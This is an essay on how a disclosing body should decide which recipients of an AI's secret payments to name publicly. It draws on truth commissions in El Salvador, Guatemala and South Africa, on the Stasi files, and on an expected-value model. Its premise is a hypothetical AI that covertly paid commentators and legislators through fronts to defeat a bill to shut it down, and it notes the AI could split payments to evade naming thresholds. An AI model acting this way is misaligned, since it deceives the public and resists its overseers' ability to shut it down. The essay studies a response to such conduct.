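After recipients have replied to their notices, the disclosing body has to decide whose names to publish. Truth commissions, which are temporary official bodies that investigate killings, torture and other abuses after a war or dictatorship, have faced a similar choice. Theirs is harder because the people they find responsible may still command soldiers or hold office. Priscilla Hayner's *Past Truths, Present Dangers* counts about 20 truth commissions up to the late 1990s. Only a few had named perpetrators, and they did so partly in the hope of creating some public and moral accountability.

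### El Salvador's names and the amnesty

El Salvador's government and the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement, ended their civil war with a peace agreement in 1992. The two sides agreed to a United Nations commission with three foreign members. One of them, Thomas Buergenthal, explained in *Truth Commissions* (2007) that in a small, polarised country it can be hard to find even a few citizens whom everyone would trust to be impartial.

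The commission reported on 15 March 1993 and named dozens of people, according to ICTJ (2016), an organisation that works on justice after conflicts. One was Roberto D'Aubuisson, a former presidential candidate who had died by then. The commission found that he had ordered the murder of Archbishop Óscar Romero (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Report Condemns Prominent Salvadorans*, 1993).

The Commission on the Truth for El Salvador's *From Madness to Hope* (1993) argues for naming the people responsible. The peace agreement had called for the complete truth, and the commissioners thought they could not tell it without names, especially when those responsible held senior posts connected with the crimes. They also thought that leaving the names out would reinforce the impunity that the agreement required them to end. They preferred to blame the individuals who gave or tolerated the orders, which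 they thought would protect institutions and punish criminals.

Early on, people "at the highest level" hinted to the commissioners that they should name individuals, because institutions don't commit crimes. By the end, people at the same level were hinting that they shouldn't. The commissioners charitably suggested that this was perhaps to protect people who had helped to make peace. A disclosing body can expect politicians to change their minds in a similar way once they can guess who is on the list, so it should publish its rule for naming before then.

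Witnesses before El Salvador's truth commission were afraid and would testify only in secret, so the people they accused could not question them. To compensate, the commission required stronger evidence before naming anyone and never relied on a single witness. It also graded the evidence for its findings as "overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient". A body publishing a list of people an AI paid could separately grade the evidence that each person received the money and the evidence of what they knew about it. Bank records might provide overwhelming evidence of a payment even when the evidence of what the person knew is barely sufficient.

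Three days after the report came out, President Alfredo Cristiani called for a general amnesty, and on 20 March the legislature passed one. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights quotes his argument that the report covered only some cases, and that it would be unjust to act against only the people it happened to mention. The amnesty ended criminal cases and even claims for compensation. El Salvador's Supreme Court struck it down on 13 July 2016.

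The timing suggests that the report prompted the amnesty, but the names may have mattered less than the legal consequences of being named. An earlier law had denied amnesty to anyone the commission named as guilty, so people on the list could face prosecution when others did not. That gave them and their allies a strong reason to change the law. The government might also have passed an amnesty even if the report had named no one, since the Inter-American Commission was already worried about one before the report was published.

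The amnesty kept the courts from acting, but the names remained public, and the UN's envoy insisted that the amnesty didn't affect the commission's recommendation that some of the people it had named should leave office. A body that names an AI's recipients can avoid part of El Salvador's problem by making sure that being on the list doesn't automatically trigger a penalty, such as a ban on public contracts.

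### Guatemala and South Africa

Guatemala's negotiators made the opposite choice. The *Agreement on the establishment of the Commission*, signed in 1994, barred the country's truth commission from "attribut[ing] responsibility to any individual". Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, described a suggestion for getting round this by naming the battalion that carried out a massacre and its commanding officer at the time, without explicitly blaming the officer. Readers would probably have blamed the officer anyway, just as they would identify the commentator if a report named the show but not its host.

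Even with the ban, the Commission for Historical Clarification's *Guatemala* attributes 93% of the violations it registered to the state. The commission also accused the armed forces of genocide, which The Nation's *Reckoning in Guatemala* describes as a surprise. A disclosing body could likewise publish most of what people need to know about the AI, including its fronts, spending and apparent aims, without naming any recipients. But people may well doubt that an AI was secretly paying commentators, whereas nobody doubted that Guatemala had an army, and names would help them check.

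South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, could grant amnesty to anyone who fully disclosed a politically motivated crime, though it would publish their name. Those who kept quiet risked prosecution. The commission called this a "carrot and stick" approach and reported that the threat of prosecution had persuaded some members of the security forces to apply for amnesty.

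The commission received 7,112 applications, granted amnesty in 849 cases and refused it in 5,392, according to USIP's *Truth Commission*. Applicants had to show that they had acted for a political objective as well as tell the truth, so a refusal didn't necessarily mean that the applicant had lied. Few trials followed, so many people who refused to cooperate seem to have lost little, and fewer people might accept the same offer from a later commission.

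A disclosing body can't offer a deceived commentator leniency for coming forward, because the commentator committed no crime. As a smaller incentive, it could leave recipients out of the official list if they tell their audiences about the money themselves.

### How unwitting recipients differ from perpetrators

The Salvadoran commission's best argument for naming was that silence protects the guilty. That argument applies to a man who knowingly played the fund's founder on video calls and to a recipient who worked out the truth and helped to hide it, but not to the commentator, who escapes no deserved punishment by staying anonymous.

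The argument about institutions may even count against naming unwitting recipients. In El Salvador, naming individuals directed blame at the people who gave the orders. Here the AI made the plan, so a list of 40 familiar names could draw attention away from the AI and towards the people it fooled.

Recipients also have less power than generals. A commentator can attack the report but can't pass an amnesty. But a group of legislators who took the AI's money could do something similar by cutting the investigators' budget or narrowing their powers. Of all recipients, these legislators have the most power to retaliate, and the public has the strongest claim to know their names.

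Communist-era informers are a closer comparison than death squads, because many of them were neither innocent nor clearly villains. In a 1996 discussion of these informers, the Chilean lawyer José Zalaquett argued that people don't deserve punishment merely for lacking heroism, since nobody can demand it (edited transcript in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Program's *Truth Commissions*, 1997). He also thought it unfair to name only some people when so many were involved, and warned against assigning blame based on files that an abusive secret police had written. A disclosing body has similar reasons not to punish recipients merely for lacking curiosity about a generous sponsor, and not to trust the AI's own notes about them.

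Germany allowed victims of the East German secret police, the Stasi, to read their own files and decide whether to make an informer's name public. The journalist Tina Rosenberg said that some informers, knowing their victims would find out, came forward first to limit the damage. This suggests that recipients are more likely to come forward if they expect the truth to come out. The historian Charles Maier was less optimistic. He pointed out that Manfred Stolpe, the premier of Brandenburg, had not disclosed his contacts with the Stasi himself, and that they became public through leaks. Stolpe said he had talked to the Stasi only to help the church.

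The authority in charge of the files then wrote a 61-page report on Stolpe that listed his conversations without deciding whether he had been an informer. Rosenberg thought this led to a healthy debate about what counted as collaboration, and said nobody had suggested the information was false. A disclosing body could treat a prominent semi-witting recipient the same way, by publishing what the person asked, heard and did and letting readers argue about the label.

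Germany's system is hard to copy in full because it relied on each file having a few identifiable victims. The commentator may have misled 100,000 viewers, and the disclosing body can't tell all of them privately. Chile's commission took another course between publication and secrecy by sending evidence about perpetrators to the courts under seal. The disclosing body could similarly give an official's name to an ethics regulator, though this helps only if the regulator can and will act on it.

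### Possible criteria

Human Rights Watch (1998) urged the South African commission to name everyone whom the evidence proved responsible for abuses. That rule is simple because guilt is the only criterion. An investigation of an AI's payments needs other criteria, since most people on its list may be guilty of nothing. Five invented recipients, all unwitting, show how much the choice of criterion matters:

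| Recipient | Amount | Audience | Connection with the shutdown bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | $4,000 campaign donation | Voters in one district | Voted on it in committee |
| Commentator | $360,000 | 100,000 followers | Campaigned against it |
| Professor with a newsletter | $20,000 | 1,500 readers | The committee's report relied on the newsletter |
| Engineering firm | $900,000 | None | None, as it only installed cooling equipment |
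| Courier | $50 | None | None |

Public office is the easiest criterion to defend, because officials use power on other people's behalf and voters can remove them. The Salvadoran commission gave special weight to senior posts when the official's duties were directly related to the crimes, and a similar condition would be sensible here. A legislator who votes on AI should expect the public to learn about an AI's donation, even a small one accepted in good faith. A town librarian whom the AI paid for translations also has a public job, but one unrelated to the AI's aims. The criterion leaves out the commentator and the professor, who may have influenced the bill more than most legislators did.

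Payment amounts are easy to measure, but they are more useful for choosing between otherwise similar recipients than for ranking all of them. If the AI paid one commentator $500 and another $360,000, viewers have more reason to reconsider how much they heard from the second. Ranking all recipients by amount would put the engineering firm first, although it sold equipment at a normal price and the public would learn little about the AI's influence from its name. An AI that knew of a payment threshold for naming recipients could also keep each payment just below it or divide the money among several fronts.

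When a recipient has a large audience, more people might want to reassess what they heard, but more people would also hear a denial, so audience size strengthens the case both for and against naming. Ranking recipients by audience size also puts the professor near the bottom, although the newsletter's 1,500 readers included the people writing the committee's report.

A payment's effect on a public decision is closest to what people would want to know, but it is the hardest to establish. The commentator opposed the bill before being paid. If the bill then fails by three votes, nobody can show that the extra videos changed any votes. Requiring proof of an effect would exclude almost everyone. A more practical criterion is whether the recipient took part in a decision that the AI had an interest in, by voting, testifying, advising officials or arguing about it in public. That would include the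 legislator, the commentator and the professor, but not the firm or the courier.

What recipients do after being privately notified is different because they can still change it. Naming a commentator adds little if they have already corrected the record, and much more if they refuse to.

If the body names people who dispute its findings, it could appear to punish them for disagreeing, and some of them may be right. South Africa's commission warned about 400 people and organisations that its report would reflect badly on them, and 15 persuaded it to drop the references, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. African Truth Panel's Report Faces Court Challenge* (1998). If the commission had treated every objection as defiance, it would presumably have published some unfair findings. Hayner (2006) describes a chance to respond before publication as the usual standard for truth commissions that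 name people. A disclosing body should check any objection thoroughly, and name the person who raised it only if the evidence still holds and they have left a false public statement uncorrected.

A reasonable rule could combine three of these criteria. Where the evidence of payment is strong, the body would name recipients who held or sought public office with some say over AI, and those who had publicly argued or advised on a decision the AI cared about, unless people in this second group corrected the record themselves before publication. It would not name anyone else, however much they earned. The legislator would be named even after correcting the record, while the commentator and the professor could avoid being named only by correcting it before publication.

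A drawback of this rule is that it would lead to naming the people whose denials could do the most harm, because recipients who reject the finding are the least likely to correct the record.

### Publishing every camp's names at once

If the AI paid people in several political camps, the body should normally publish all the names on the same day. Suppose it named opponents of the shutdown bill in March and supporters in June. The supporters would have three months to use the first list against the opponents, and the opponents would have decided that the investigation was partisan before the second list appeared. Leaks can have the same effect. At the Harvard meeting, the writer Lawrence Weschler described how Czechoslovakia's secret police files had come out selectively, often for political purposes, and called the result a disaster.

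South Africa's commission published its findings on all sides together in October 1998. It attributed most of the gross violations to the apartheid state, but also held the African National Congress (ANC), which had led the struggle against apartheid and now governed the country, responsible for some. On the day the report was due, the ANC went to court to stop the commission from publishing the parts about it, and lost. F. W. de Klerk, the last president of the apartheid era, had sued three days earlier.

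In The Christian Science Monitor's article *S. Africa's Truth Report*, a human rights lawyer said that opposition from both parties suggested the truth report was probably very balanced. A careless report can also annoy everybody, so a disclosing body can't take much reassurance from such opposition.

*Perpetrator Findings as Artificial Even-handedness*, by the political philosopher André du Toit, traces the ANC's anger to the commission's decision to make findings against perpetrators. The commission had insisted that apartheid and the struggle against it were not morally equal, but once it made findings against the government, it had to make them against the ANC too. Nelson Mandela, then president, referred to "an artificial even-handedness" that seemed to place people fighting a just war alongside the defenders of an inhuman system. He still welcomed the report, and his government endorsed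 it. Publishing the findings against both sides together did not prevent the objections, though it may have made the report harder to dismiss as one side's work.

Unwitting recipients of an AI's money have committed no atrocities, so listing them alongside their opponents should be less offensive. The list could still create a false balance. If the AI spent $2.8 million on opponents of the bill and $200,000 on supporters, a report that gave both camps equal prominence would mislead readers about the AI's goal. The body should apply the same rule to every recipient, publish the total for each camp, and accept a lopsided list if the payments were lopsided. Naming a few marginal recipients just to make the list look balanced would harm them.

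Du Toit thinks Chile's commission succeeded partly because it had equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the former military regime. A disclosing body could ask representatives of both camps to agree on the naming rule before they see the list of recipients. A balanced group of rule-makers can reassure readers without distorting who gets named.

Lawsuits can disrupt a simultaneous release. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* recounts that the commission gave de Klerk notice of its intended finding on 1 September 1998 and that he sued on 26 October, three days before publication was due. The commission blacked out the finding because a court order might otherwise have stopped the whole report. De Klerk later accepted a negotiated version, which the full commission never voted on.

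If a court blocks only one camp's names, the body has to choose between publishing a one-sided list and letting one litigant delay everyone else's names. It could publish the finding about the AI and the totals for each camp on time, and hold back all the names for a fixed period. That period should be short, perhaps a month, because a longer delay would give every recipient a reason to sue. The body should then publish whatever names the court allows and explain why the others are missing.

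### A worked example

The body may still hesitate to name a popular commentator who is likely to deny the finding. A simple calculation can show what the choice depends on. All its numbers are assumed, and nobody has measured them for people an AI has paid.

- *F* = 100,000 is the number of people who follow the commentator.
- *e* = 0.2 is the share of followers who reject the finding if the commentator denies it.
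- *n* = 0.5 is the chance that the commentator denies it if the body names them.
- *m* = 0.7 is the chance of a denial if the body shields them and their name leaks.
- *p* is the chance of a leak, including the chance that readers work out the name.

The example makes *m* higher than *n* because a leaked name usually arrives without the careful description that an official report can give.

If the body names the commentator, it should expect to lose *F* × *e* × *n* = 10,000 believers. If it shields them, a loss occurs only if the name leaks and the commentator then denies the finding, so the expected loss is *F* × *e* × *p* × *m* = 14,000 × *p*. The extra cost of naming is the difference:

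*F* × *e* × (*n* − *p* × *m*) = 10,000 − 14,000 × *p*

Naming also provides accountability and avoids the distrust that redactions cause. Suppose the body considers these benefits worth 3,000 believers. If *p*, the chance of a leak, is 0.1, the harm from naming is 8,600 believers, which outweighs the benefits, so the body should shield the commentator. If *p* is 0.6, the harm is only 1,600 believers, so the body should name the commentator. The two options are equal at *p* = 0.5.

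The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the name would stay secret, and some withheld names have come out quickly. Argentina's truth commission left perpetrators' names out of its report in September 1984. By November the magazine *El Periodista de Buenos Aires* had published a list of them without official permission, which led to a public dispute with the government (Raices, 2022, *Derechos humanos, prensa y política en la inmediata posdictadura*). The blacked-out finding about De Klerk stayed secret for one day before *What FW did not want you to see* (Barrell, 1998) reported its substance in a South African newspaper. Reporters identified Tenet Media's commentators just as fast. A 0.6 chance that a withheld name comes out may therefore be too low for a famous recipient in a detailed report, while 0.1 may be too high for a courier.

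If private notice and careful wording reduce *n* from 0.5 to 0.2, the harm from naming at *p* = 0.1 falls to 2,600, so the body should name the commentator after all.

But a body that gives notice to everyone also prepares the people it shields. If their names leak, they are less likely to be surprised because they have already seen the evidence, so *m* should fall too. If *m* falls from 0.7 to 0.28, in the same proportion as *n*, the cost of naming at *p* = 0.1 rises to 3,440 and the body should go back to shielding.

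| Assumptions | Cost of naming at *p* = 0.1 | Cost of naming at *p* = 0.6 | Name if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice: *n* = 0.5, *m* = 0.7 | 8,600 (shield) | 1,600 (name) | 0.50 |
| Notice lowers only *n*, to 0.2 | 2,600 (name) | −4,400 (name) | 0.07 |
| Notice also lowers *m*, to 0.28 | 3,440 (shield) | 640 (name) | 0.18 |

A negative value means that naming would preserve more believers than shielding. In the last row, notice reduces both the damage from naming and the damage from a leak, which was the main risk of shielding. At *p* = 0.1, the body should name if *m* is above 0.5 and shield if it is below. Giving notice is worthwhile because it lowers the expected loss whichever option the body chooses.

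Other assumptions matter as much. With no notice and a leak chance of 0.1, shielding is better only if *e* is above about 0.07, so the body should name the commentator if a denial persuades only one follower in 20.

The benefit of naming may also not be fixed at 3,000. If the name leaks, the public gets much of the accountability anyway, so official naming adds less. If it adds nothing after a leak, the expected benefit is 3,000 × (1 − *p*), which is 1,200 at *p* = 0.6. That is less than the harm of 1,600, so the body should shield the commentator, whereas the original calculation favoured naming. However, a leak might also make people angrier about the secrecy, which would favour naming.

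### What is wrong with counting believers

The calculation trades accountability for believers, and the figure of 3,000 is arbitrary. The body could choose 1,000 to protect the commentator or 10,000 because it disliked them, and the arithmetic would make either decision look objective.

Even with an honest figure, the method has perverse results. Suppose one recipient will certainly deny the finding, whether the body names them or their name leaks, and another will certainly accept it. At a leak chance of 0.1, naming the first reduces the expected number of people who believe the finding by 18,000, while naming the second doesn't reduce it at all. The body would therefore name the honest recipient and shield the one who threatened to lie. Other recipients who understood this would all have a reason to threaten a denial.

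The method also favours popular people. If the benefit stays at 3,000, naming a commentator with a million followers does far more harm than good, while one with 10,000 is always worth naming. The body could avoid this by assuming that accountability matters more for larger audiences. If it sets the benefit at 3% of the audience, *F* no longer affects the decision. But recipients with unusually loyal followers (a high *e*) would still get more protection. In El Salvador, a similar calculation might have led the commission to leave out the generals and politicians with the most devoted supporters, whose names mattered most.

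The formula does not include harm to the recipient. The courier has no followers, so naming them would lose no believers, and the formula would justify it for even a tiny gain in transparency, which hardly anyone would think was fair.

A defender of the calculation could reply that the body makes these trade-offs anyway and should make them openly. If it names the commentator when the chance of a leak is 0.1 and *n* is 0.5, it accepts an expected loss of 8,600 believers and should know that. This is a good reason to do the arithmetic, but not to decide by arithmetic alone whether voters learn who funded their legislator.

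The body should therefore apply the naming rule first. If the rule requires it to name somebody, it can still use the calculation to help decide how much effort to put into notice and wording, and whether to wait. Waiting may be justified if the AI is still paying people and the public urgently needs to believe the warning, because the body can add a name later but can't take one back. When it publishes the finding, the body should set a date for releasing the names, so that a delay doesn't shield recipients permanently. The body can rely more on the calculation in cases that the rule leaves open, such as that of a retired official who gave informal advice on the bill, provided it also considers the harm to that person.
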